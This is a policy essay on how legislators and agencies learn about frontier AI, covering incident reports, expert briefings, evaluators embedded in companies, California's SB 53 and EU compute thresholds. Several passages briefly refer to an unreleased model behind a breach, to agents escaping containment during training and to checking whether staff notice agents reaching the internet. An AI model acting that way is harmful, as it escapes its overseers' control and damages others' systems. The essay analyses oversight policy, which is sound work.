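A report can't change any official's mind if nobody in the government reads it. Arnold and Llerena make this objection in terms of cost, arguing that most of a company's expense is in producing the information, and that this expense is wasted if the report then sits in an agency with little authority. Even a short message to the right agency can wait a day and a half, as the Australian email did.

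The objection is strongest for confidential reports. Journalists, academics and rival companies can read a published safety framework and tell legislators about its faults, even if the state employs nobody to do so. After the Hugging Face breach, outside experts and employees of several AI companies worked through the public facts on blogs and social media. Outsiders can't do this with a summary that only a few officials in an emergency agency may open. California made itself more dependent on its own staff by keeping the reports on internal use secret.

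Governments are hiring some people to read the disclosures. The EU added 38 people to its AI Office in the summer of 2026, according to Financial Express. New York will charge large developers a share of the cost of administering their disclosures, so its new office should have funding that grows with its work. In California, one contributor to the Carnegie report has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, though two others have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to Ziosi, the state still has to work out, among other things, how to sort incident reports by urgency.

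Audits could reduce how much expert reading officials have to do themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois requirement as a shift from relying on developers' own documents to independent verification. An auditor with access to the company can check whether it follows its own framework, and a summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists rules on access, reporting and publication. An official could then read the auditor's findings instead of thousands of internal documents.

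However, a compliance audit can't easily correct a framework's omissions. Suppose a company promises to assess a model before more than 1,000 employees use it, then gives it to 900 employees for three months without an assessment. The auditor may truthfully report that the company kept its promise, and an official who reads only that conclusion won't learn that 900 employees used an unassessed model.

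Standard forms would make the reports easier to compare. In SB 53, the legislature found that voluntary reporting had not been consistent or sufficient, and called for standardised reports. If every company answered the same questions in the same order, an official could quickly compare their answers and notice which companies had left one blank.

But whoever designs the form has to know what to ask. A form with a space for the release date but none for the first day of internal use would keep reinforcing its readers' simplified picture. New York could fix such an omission more easily than California because its new office can make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. In California, amendments removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. It would help to also ask when staff first used the model and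 what further training it has had since the last report.

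## Does expert input correct officials' picture?

Officials often change their positions when given good evidence. Researchers have shown this in experiments with American legislators and Brazilian mayors, on subjects such as college scholarships and tax letters. It is less certain that experts can correct an official's picture of how companies develop frontier AI, because these experiments did not test it and the experts who see that work most closely rarely report to the people who write laws.

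### What happens when officials get research

In *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, Zelizer (2018) reported an experiment in a state legislature. He worked as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators interested in veterans' affairs and offered 76 of their colleagues private briefings on pending bills. Each legislator heard about four of the study's 16 bills, chosen at random, and received a one-page report on each. Zelizer then recorded which legislators cosponsored each bill, meaning they publicly put their names to it.

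Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills he had briefed them on and 8.1% of those he had not. The relative increase was more than 60%, but the absolute increase was only about five percentage points. In the Niskanen Center podcast *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise* (2022), he described this as one more cosponsor for every 20 legislators he talked to. The briefings mostly persuaded legislators who already leaned towards a bill, and did little to convince those unlikely to support it.

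One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticized. The sponsor fixed it before the House voted, yet legislators who had heard about the error were still about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill. Zelizer chose this bill for attention only afterwards, so the result may not hold for others. If it does hold, legislators learned something true from the briefing but kept that impression after it was out of date. Expert briefings on frontier AI carry the same risk, because a correct account of how companies train models may be wrong a year later.

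Information also spread between colleagues. Legislators in this state shared offices, and Zelizer estimated that his briefings affected officemates about 60% as much as the legislators he briefed. On the same podcast, the political scientist Christian Fong described a similar pattern in Congress. When a member joins a committee mid-session, colleagues who had cosponsored that member's bills start voting with the member more often on the committee's subjects. An expert may therefore need to reach only a few well-placed legislators, though a mistake could spread the same way. Zelizer warns that the spread would probably be smaller on a contested issue.

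Who provides the information seems to matter too. In four experiments in two state legislatures, *Limits of Lobbying* found that a nonpartisan legislative staffer influenced legislators more than a passionate advocate or professional lobbyist did.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with Brazilian municipalities. In the first, 764 officials, most of them mayors, estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise test scores. They had lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result of a real study. On average, they gave up tickets worth about $36. Officials who saw a result generally moved their estimates towards it, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

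The officials rightly gave more weight to large studies than to small ones. But they did not distinguish between studies from the United States and those from developing countries, where conditions might be closer to Brazil's. The equivalent mistake with frontier AI would be to accept a safety test without asking whether the tested model had the same tools and safeguards as the one people will use.

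The second experiment tested whether research changes actual policy. Hjort and colleagues randomly invited about half of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. In the control group, 32% of municipalities used such letters 15 to 24 months later. Attending the session raised the chance of using them by 10 percentage points. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so the invitation itself raised use by about four points (0.38 × 10).

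A mayor can adopt a cheap, simple reminder letter without knowing why it works, but a frontier AI law usually needs a legislative majority, and choosing its trigger well requires some idea of what happens inside an AI company.

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, tested whether party loyalty stops officials from learning from experts. In a national survey, he showed American state and local policy-makers established expert findings on three policy debates, choosing some findings that would suit Republicans and others that would suit Democrats. Respondents moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their party. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, reran his analysis and got nearly the same results. An error in the calculations is therefore unlikely, but a new sample of officials might still answer differently.

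Lee's result is more encouraging than the studies Cruz cites, in which politicians interpreted facts through their existing attitudes. Officials may come to interpret facts about frontier AI in the same way if the subject becomes more partisan.

Officials respond much more to strong evidence than to weak evidence. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment with 232 elected local officials in the United States. Those who read strong evidence for a policy, from several large studies, raised their support by about one point on a seven-point scale. Weak evidence, such as a single small study or a news report, barely changed officials' support.

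This is sensible, but much of the evidence about frontier AI consists of single tests and unusual incidents. Officials who discount anecdotes may therefore discount even an expert's accurate account of the Hugging Face breach, although a single case is enough to show that an unreleased model *can* do harm.

These experiments measured officials' views of particular policies and how they acted on those views, not their understanding of how an industry works. An official could learn from an expert that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP misses some capable models, vote to change it, and still believe that nothing can go wrong before release.

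### Who advises governments about frontier AI

Governments learn about frontier AI through several channels, but none combines close access to the models with a duty on officials to act.

| Channel | Who supplies the knowledge | Who pays | Access to models | Must officials respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government researchers | UK government | Often before release, if the company agrees | No |
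| US testing centre (CAISSI) | Government staff, with some private partners | US government | Voluntary | No |
| EU scientific panel | Independent experts | European Commission | Information the Commission can demand | No, but an alert can start an investigation |
| International AI Safety Report | More than 100 researchers | Mainly the UK government | Mostly published evidence | No |
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed 1995) | Staff and outside advisers | US Congress | None (it predated these models) | No |
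| Congressional fellows | Technologists placed in offices | Mostly private funders | None of their own | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Nonprofits and companies | The AI company, or the evaluator's own funders | Similar to an employee's, within agreed limits | No |

Testers inside government can inform officials most directly about what AI laboratories are building. The UK's AI Security Institute employs its own researchers, and Transformer reports that the government exempted it from the usual civil service pay limits to help it attract them. But its access to American models depends on others. In September 2026, Anthropic did not give it Mythos 5.1 to test before release. Later that month, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models abroad until American authorities had tested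 them.

The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so British officials had not completely lost this source of information. Still, their understanding of frontier AI may be several models out of date when they need it.

The American centre has a different problem. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. Two former officials told the news agency anonymously that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally.

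Some people think this closeness could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear that politics will alter its findings. Legislators in Albany or Sacramento can't learn from tests that the centre reports only privately. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* similarly reports that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but did not release it.

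The centre still publishes guidance. With two security agencies, it issued ten practices for handling incidents that occur while a company trains or evaluates a model, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. They include confirming that agents are contained before letting them resume work, and telling the government what happened. The centre's staff evidently know that danger can begin before release. But the practices are voluntary, and their publication doesn't show that anyone in Congress has learned the same thing.

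### A panel that can raise an alarm

The EU has given outside experts a formal way to warn officials. The AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts, which can have up to 60 members under the Commission's rules. Under Article 90, the panel can send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons.

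The second ground can correct a mistake caused by the compute threshold. If a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP turned out to be excellent at cyberattacks, the panel could explain to the AI Office why the presumption didn't cover it. The Commission could then demand documents, evaluate the model itself, and designate it as posing systemic risk. It doesn't have to do any of this, because under the Act it "may" use its powers after an alert.

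The panel probably sees less of unreleased models. The Act's definition excludes models still used only for research, so an alert about one could fail on legal grounds. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from a developer on its behalf, but it must first suspect something worth asking about.

The International AI Safety Report has a much wider audience. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 100 experts contribute, with advice from representatives nominated by about 30 countries and several international bodies. The report summarises research without recommending policies, which helps governments that disagree about regulation accept a common account of the facts.

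The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report shows how quickly an expert account can become outdated. Writing finished on December 5, 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced test results for o3, a reasoning model that did far better than earlier ones on several difficult tests, and Bengio had to add a note about the results before the report came out in January. Shorter updates have since appeared between the yearly editions.

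### Experts on a legislature's own staff

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 as its own source of technical advice, and the office produced about 750 reports before Congress closed it. Committee heads requested the studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. When it closed, the office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money.

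The office's work on polygraphs (lie detectors) shows what it could do. In 1983, it reported that there was little scientific evidence for using them to screen employees. Five years later, Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The report was at most one of several causes, since trade unions and civil liberties groups had also campaigned for the ban, but it gave legislators an answer based on evidence to a question about how a technology works.

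The successor is a team at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress. Transformer reports that the team has grown from 49 people to more than 100 since 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls the team "better than nothing" but not a full replacement.

Fellowships partly fill the gap by placing technologists in congressional offices temporarily. A fellow works close to the decision-maker and can answer a question on the day of a vote, much as Zelizer did when he briefed legislators. Critics object that many fellowships are linked to the technology industry. Kosar considers the fellowships broadly positive but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise it could hire itself. Offices without such help often get briefings from the companies instead.

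Staff and fellows are well placed to explain a model to a legislator, but their explanations depend on where they got their own knowledge. A fellow who left an AI company two years ago may describe development as it was then. A fellow who has never worked at one will depend on the same public documents as everyone else, which often leave out how companies use their models internally.

### Evaluators inside the companies

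In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains how this differs from ordinary outside testing. Until recently, testers often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. They could not see what earlier versions had done during training or internal use, or check whether the company's monitoring covered every place where staff used the model. Apollo argues that tests of a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier.

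Apollo is an evaluator, so it stands to gain from such arrangements. Its argument about timing is still sound, because OpenAI itself dates the first signs of trouble to two months before the breach.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give this kind of access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

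These evaluators may soon understand frontier development better than anyone else outside the companies. But they have no duty to brief officials, and officials have no duty to read what they publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that companies can also influence what evaluators see, which risks they investigate and what the public learns.

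Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims. This would be more useful to officials than a general impression of the company's culture. For example, a company might claim that no agent in training can reach the internet without staff noticing within an hour. Evaluators could check that against records, and an official who read the result would learn that agents are active during training and whether anyone is watching them. The method depends on choosing the right claims, since a company could offer ten easy ones and none about internal use.

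### From the California report to SB 53

California is the best case for tracing expert advice into a frontier AI law. Governor Newsom asked for a report when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. A working group released a draft in March 2025 and the final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, in June. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

| Advice in the report | What SB 53 does |
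|---|---|
| Make developers more open about safety and security | Requires published safety frameworks and transparency reports |
| Make them more open about how they acquire training data | Nothing (a separate 2024 law requires summaries of training data) |
| Encourage assessment by outsiders | Makes large developers say how they use outside assessors, but doesn't require them to use any |
| Protect independent researchers who test models from legal threats | Nothing |
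| Protect whistleblowers, perhaps beyond a company's employees | Protects employees who work on the most serious risks |
| Collect reports of harmful events from developers and users | Requires developers to report critical incidents and lets the public report them |
| Combine compute with other measures, and keep thresholds up to date | Combines compute with revenue for some duties, and orders a yearly review of the definitions |

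The report and the law overlap considerably, and both Newsom and the bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, credited the report. The timing supports them on the transparency and incident-reporting duties, which Wiener added in July 2025, a few weeks after the report's final version appeared.

Other parts can't have come from the report. SB 53 already protected whistleblowers in February, before the working group had published its draft. SB 1047, which Wiener wrote before the working group existed, also protected whistleblowers and required published safety plans, incident reports and outside audits. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had already promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks.

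Another possible explanation is political. Wiener needed the signature of a governor who had just vetoed his previous bill and had asked experts what to do instead. Following the experts' advice was a good way to get that signature, whether or not Wiener or anyone else in the legislature had learned anything from the report. On this account, the experts helped settle which rules were acceptable, and may have had more influence on what Wiener left out than on what he included. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and SB 53 does not.

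In some places, the law departs from the report. According to the report, a developer's general features, such as its size, are a poor basis for deciding whom to regulate, but the law reserves several duties for companies with revenue above $500 million. That condition spares small companies paperwork, so it probably reflects a political priority rather than a misreading of the advice. Lawmakers also dropped mandatory audits, which opponents had resisted, apparently as a compromise.

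A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by comparing each version of the bill with the draft and final reports, then asking Wiener's staff why each clause changed. The researcher could also ask members who voted for the bill what they remembered from the report. If few had opened it, the advice reached the law through the sponsor and the governor without changing most legislators' picture of AI.

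### When experts share a simplified picture

Experts can also mislead officials, because experts use mental models too. In Boine's account of the EU's compute threshold, lawmakers adopted a belief held by safety researchers. If she is right, expert input supplied the simplified picture in that case rather than correcting it.

The picture may also suit the industry, since many people who know how companies train frontier models work for those companies or used to. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in a 2023 *Science* article that about 70% of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. A government that wants advisers with recent, first-hand experience will mostly be choosing among people with ties to developers, and if it insists on complete independence, it may get advice from people who haven't seen a large training run.

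Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control, doesn't require bribery. The legal scholar James Kwak describes a milder process, "cultural capture," in which regulators adopt an industry's way of seeing things because they respect its people and spend time with them. An embedded evaluator who eats lunch with engineers for six months is exposed to the same influence.

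*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Kevin Wei and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI policy experts about how the industry might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Ten mentioned the capture of academic research, and nine mentioned the management of information that only companies have. The interviews show what informed people worry about, but not how often these things happen or whether they have changed officials' beliefs.

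Some ties are easy to see, such as those between Anthropic and its first embedded evaluator, the consultancy Accenture. The two already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the work. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should evaluate a company they have other significant business with. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic's money, but it has a reason to keep a partner happy.

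Interests can also enter through the tools, because whoever writes a test helps to decide which dangers the government will notice. CAISSI's new chemistry test came out of a partnership with the company Scale AI, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 questions about requests that could serve good or harmful purposes. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Nothing suggests that the questions favour anyone, and Scale keeps them private so that developers can't train their models on them.

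The California report had a similar connection. Fei-Fei Li, one of its three lead authors, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and runs an AI company whose investors include Andreessen Horowitz, which also opposed the bill. The report still recommended several duties that developers might have preferred to avoid, including some that the legislature later left out.

Even experts without any such interest make poor forecasts. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI specialists and people with excellent forecasting records how likely an AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The specialists' median answer was 8.6%, and the forecasters' was 2.3%. Models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

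Experts have also overestimated how fast AI would progress. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies most modern AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists in large numbers. Hinton later said he had meant only reading images, which is one part of a radiologist's job. Because experts err in both directions, officials can't correct for their errors by always expecting progress to be faster, or always slower, than experts predict.

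### What can officials do about one-sided advice?

The usual reply is to put people with different interests and opinions on the same panel. Zelizer's study gives this some support. He briefed legislators on behalf of a group with mixed political views, which theories of how legislators learn predict they will trust more than a single partisan source. The Office of Technology Assessment balanced its board on the same principle. But a mixed panel helps only if its members differ on the point that matters. A committee of engineers, academics and campaigners might argue for weeks about how dangerous AI is while all assuming that the danger starts at release.

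Publishing experts' disagreements is more useful than asking a panel to agree on one sentence. Suppose five of ten experts put the chance of a dangerous capability appearing next year at 10%, and the other five put it at 90%. Their average is 50%, which none of them believes. An official who sees both estimates can ask why they differ, and may find that one group is thinking of pretraining and the other of better tools and more inference compute.

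Governments can also make experts declare their interests. Members of the EU's scientific panel must be independent of AI providers and publish a declaration. Declarations help journalists and rivals check for bias, but they may do less for the person receiving the advice. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when they had to disclose this incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to compensate.

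The participants were not officials, and real experts have reputations to protect. The result still suggests removing conflicts of interest where possible, for instance by paying evaluators from a common fund instead of having each company pay its own. Where officials have to rely on an adviser who has a conflict, they could ask for dated predictions that anyone can check. An adviser who expects compute thresholds to keep working could predict whether a model trained below 10^25 FLOP will match today's best models at cyberattacks by the end of 2027. If the prediction is wrong, officials will have a reason to question the adviser's other claims.

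## Which rules still work when the picture behind them is wrong?

Even good advice goes out of date, so legislators also need rules that do less damage when the picture behind them is wrong. No available design removes the need for an accurate picture, but some let officials correct a wrong one later, and others rely on facts that are easier to observe than what happens in a training run.

### Thresholds that officials can change

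The simplest design lets an agency change a number without a new law. Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu), the Commission has to amend the compute threshold "when necessary" to keep up with the state of the art. It does so through a delegated act, which is secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months.

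Someone still has to decide when to change the threshold and by how much. Erben and colleagues suggested reviewing it twice a year, or tying it to a formula, such as one tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. A formula can update the threshold even when officials are busy, but it assumes that training scale is what matters. If the largest run grew tenfold while important progress came from elsewhere, the threshold would still rise tenfold. The formula also needs a reliable figure for the largest run, and the leading companies no longer publish enough to calculate one.

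A law can also set a date for its own review or expiry. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would require a regulator to review a threshold of 10^26 FLOP at fixed intervals and eventually replace it with a definition based on capabilities. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Nine years is too long to wait to correct a technical mistake. Nine years before 2026, researchers had only just introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

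An expiry date can also end a rule that almost everyone wants to keep. In July 2023, the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a federal programme of security standards for high-risk chemical plants. One senator blocked a quick vote, and the programme's legal authority lapsed.

ARI's plan guards against a different danger, that a regulator will weaken its standards under pressure. The regulator may add to the list of kinds of risk that developers must assess but may never remove one, and a new standard may not leave the public less safe than the last. The drawback is that a mistake in the list stays there until Congress corrects it.

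### Several criteria, or a test of the model

The AI Act uses more than compute to decide whether a model poses systemic risk. Under Article 51, reproduced in *EU AI Act*, a model also qualifies if technical evaluation shows that it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. In making that decision, the Commission considers the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the model's size, its training data and compute, its types of input and output, its benchmark results, and how many businesses and people use it.

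A list like this can cover a dangerous model whose training compute is low. But the Annex gives no weights for its criteria, so a company can't easily predict whether its model will be covered. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act writes uncertainty about these models into law instead of resolving it, and that "systemic risk" has become a flexible but uncertain legal category.

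How a law combines its criteria also matters. California reserves its heavier duties for developers that pass both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold, whereas a model needs to meet only one of the EU's criteria. Requiring every criterion spares more harmless models than requiring just one, but it also misses more dangerous ones.

The presumptions are rebuttable, as Pinsent Masons explains, so companies can argue that a model above a threshold shouldn't count. This corrects mistakes in only one direction, because a company has good reason to tell the Commission that its model is safer than its compute suggests, but little reason to volunteer that a smaller model is more dangerous.

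A capability trigger depends directly on what a model can do. For example, a law could cover any model that completes a simulated attack on a company's network. The law would apply whether the skill came from pretraining, reinforcement learning or a method nobody has invented yet.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) doubted that such triggers were ready. Experts disagreed about which properties were dangerous and how to measure them. Those properties would also probably appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. If the main purpose of regulation is to gather evidence before the danger is clear, a trigger that waits for clear danger comes too late. These objections are weaker now for hacking, because models broke into real organisations in 2026, but they still apply to rarer and less familiar dangers.

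### Rules for the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead. The law would cover companies that spend more than a certain amount each year on AI research or computing. American law already regulates banks and insurers at the company level, partly because their products change too quickly for a separate rule on each.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which appeared in September 2024, the same month that Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI relied on reinforcement learning for this advance, though many people had expected a much larger model. Even a far smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan think SB 1047 would almost certainly have missed o1-mini.

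A company-level trigger based on yearly spending also lets a regulator determine whether a company is covered without settling some awkward questions about counting compute. One is whether the lost operations count when a training run fails halfway and engineers restart it from a saved copy. Another is whether to count the compute that another model used to write the training data. Ball and Ramakrishnan add a harder case, in which a model above the threshold discovers a better network design, and the company uses that design to train a powerful model below the threshold. Two states could answer these questions differently and disagree about whether the same model is above the threshold.

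The duties can also go beyond individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention protecting secret algorithms and watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. Neither duty depends on which model the company is training.

This design also assumes that dangerous models come from companies that spend a lot. It would miss a small firm that found a cheap method or modified a model whose weights anyone can download, and it could burden a large company whose models are harmless. The California report's advice against using a developer's size to decide whom to regulate applies here, although spending on AI is a better guide than general revenue.

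Current laws already mix the two approaches. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy* describes the main duties in the California and New York laws as falling on large frontier developers, but a developer qualifies only by training a model above the compute threshold. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), signatories to the Code must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. These duties make sense however a company trains its models, but they apply only if it has a model with systemic risk.

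### Principles first, details later

A legislature can also avoid describing the technology in detail. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle, such as a duty to make frontier systems safe and secure, with a rule that requires a particular test. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and make it clearer what companies must do, but they go out of date sooner than principles and encourage box-ticking.

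"From Principles to Rules" recommends that policy-makers start mostly with principles, have regulators and outsiders watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulator's staff and skills. The requirements would probably become more specific as people learned what works.

Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind their advice and say that relying more on rules might be better if those assumptions are wrong. One assumption is that regulators have limited expertise and information. Another, in tension with the first, is that regulators are better at judging a company's safety practices than at writing detailed rules. This is plausible, since people can often judge work they couldn't do themselves. But a regulator who doesn't know that a company's staff use models before release may approve a safety plan that only takes effect on release day. A vague principle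 lets her correct this mistake without new legislation, but it doesn't help her notice it.

The EU's rules show that details can be added later. The AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Code of Practice adds the four responsibilities, and the Commission's October 2026 report adds a detailed checklist for allocating them. Other parts of the rules remain close to principles. For example, it would be difficult to prove that a company had broken its duty to promote a "healthy risk culture".

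Case-by-case discretion goes further still, because officials decide about each model as it appears. The law doesn't need to contain a theory of AI, but officials rely heavily on their own, and outsiders have no text to criticise. ARI says the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models on criteria it hasn't specified. ARI's own plan would keep a narrower emergency power. An order to stop a dangerous activity would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

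### An invented case

The following companies, models and test results are invented. Company A trains a model in the traditional way, using 5 × 10^25 FLOP, most of it for pretraining. A year later, Company B trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth as much. Company B relies more on reinforcement learning and lets its model reason for a long time about each problem. Both models succeed in 40% of simulated attacks on a hospital's network. If Company B's model has to answer quickly, it succeeds in only 3%.

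Both companies spend $2 billion a year on AI and have released their models in Europe. The table shows which designs would cover each model.

| Design | Covers A's model? | Covers B's model? | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 10^25 FLOP | Yes | No | Training compute |
| Threshold raised to 10^26 | No | No | Training compute |
| Threshold lowered to 5 × 10^24 | Yes | Yes, along with many weaker models | That developers now need less compute for the same ability |
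| Threshold of 10^25 with a yearly review | Yes | Only after a review lowers the threshold | The same, in time for the review |
| Threshold of 10^25, or designation on several criteria | Yes | If the Commission designates it | What the model can do, or how widely people use it |
| Capability trigger at 25% success in the simulated attack | Yes | Only if the test allows long reasoning | Which test to use and how much inference compute to allow |
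| Company spending above $500 million a year | Yes | Yes | The company's accounts |
| Broad principles for all developers | Yes | Yes | Whether each company's precautions are good enough |
| Case-by-case discretion | If officials act | If officials act | That the model exists and why it is dangerous |

Raising the threshold to 10^26, as Erben and colleagues recommend, would exclude both models. Their formula would also exclude them if the largest known run used 10^27 FLOP. They could reply that this is intended, because the Commission can designate exceptions. But someone has to notice those exceptions, and a higher threshold creates more of them.

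Lowering the threshold catches Company B's model but creates more work. If 60 models lay between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP and only this one was dangerous, the regulator would also have to deal with the 59 others. The capability trigger avoids that work once the models have been tested, but someone has to pay for testing all 60, and a hurried tester would clear the dangerous one.

The company trigger works best here because Company B is rich. If Company B were a start-up spending $40 million a year, the regulator would have to rely on broad principles, a capability test, designation or discretion. If the start-up also kept the model to itself, the EU might not be able to designate the model either, because research models are excluded. A law that applied both to large spenders and to any model that passed a capability test would cover most versions of this case, provided someone tested the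 start-up's model.

A law can also cover the right company but impose the wrong duties on it. If the only duty were to test before public release, Company B could still use an untested model internally for months. The legislature would have corrected its view of who makes dangerous models but would still wrongly assume that the danger begins at public release.

### The European threshold since 2025

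The EU has had the power to update its threshold for "systemic" AI models, and plenty of reasons to use it. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the presumption that a model above it is systemic.

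By February 2026, the plan had become tentative. Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026) relayed press reports of an internal Commission document that listed a possible revision for 2026. The document gave low priority to clarifying the other criteria for systemic risk and to rules on paying the scientific panel, so the Commission planned to postpone work on the mechanism that could make up for a poor threshold. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

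The EU then amended the AI Act itself, effective July 27, 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* says the amendments neither suspended nor delayed the duties on general-purpose models. The main changes described in Mondaq's *EU AI Act* are later deadlines for high-risk systems, a ban on nonconsensual AI-generated intimate images, and less overlap with other laws. They do not include a new compute threshold. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes more cosmetic than real and said Brussels had mostly bought time, though she was objecting to excessive demands on high-risk systems.

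In October, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, defended the Act's ability to keep up, saying that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle and that the Commission can draw on a panel of 60 experts (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). No report of a new threshold seems to have appeared by the end of that month, so it was apparently still 10^25.

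Amending the Act took about eight months from the Commission's proposal and needed the agreement of Parliament and the governments. The Commission can change the threshold by a much simpler procedure, but the threshold apparently stayed the same for at least fifteen months after the Commission was known to be planning an update. The length of the procedure therefore can't be the main reason for the delay.

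### Why officials leave an update power unused

One likely reason is that nothing forces a decision, since the Act's wording is "when necessary", with no date. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that the Commission can decide when to adopt a measure if the law doesn't set a deadline. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, also argue that several AI frameworks, including the Act, contain ways to make changes but don't specify what information should lead to one.

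The people asking for an update also disagree about its direction, so an official can agree that the 10^25 threshold is out of date and still not know whether to raise or lower it. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while a small staff is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues add that society may learn to defend itself against a capability, which is another reason to raise it.

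Staff time probably mattered as well. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began in August 2026, and the internal document put the procedures for using them first. That was reasonable, since a perfect threshold is of little use to an office that can't yet open an investigation. But the need for procedures doesn't explain why the criteria for designation had to wait too, unless the same few people would have done both jobs.

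Lobbying is a weaker explanation than it may seem, because the known pressure from France and Germany was for a higher threshold, which they haven't got. Lobbying could still have caused delay by making any change look like a concession. That may be why the Commission preferred to keep the threshold separate from its wider effort to simplify digital law, but there is no direct evidence of its motive.

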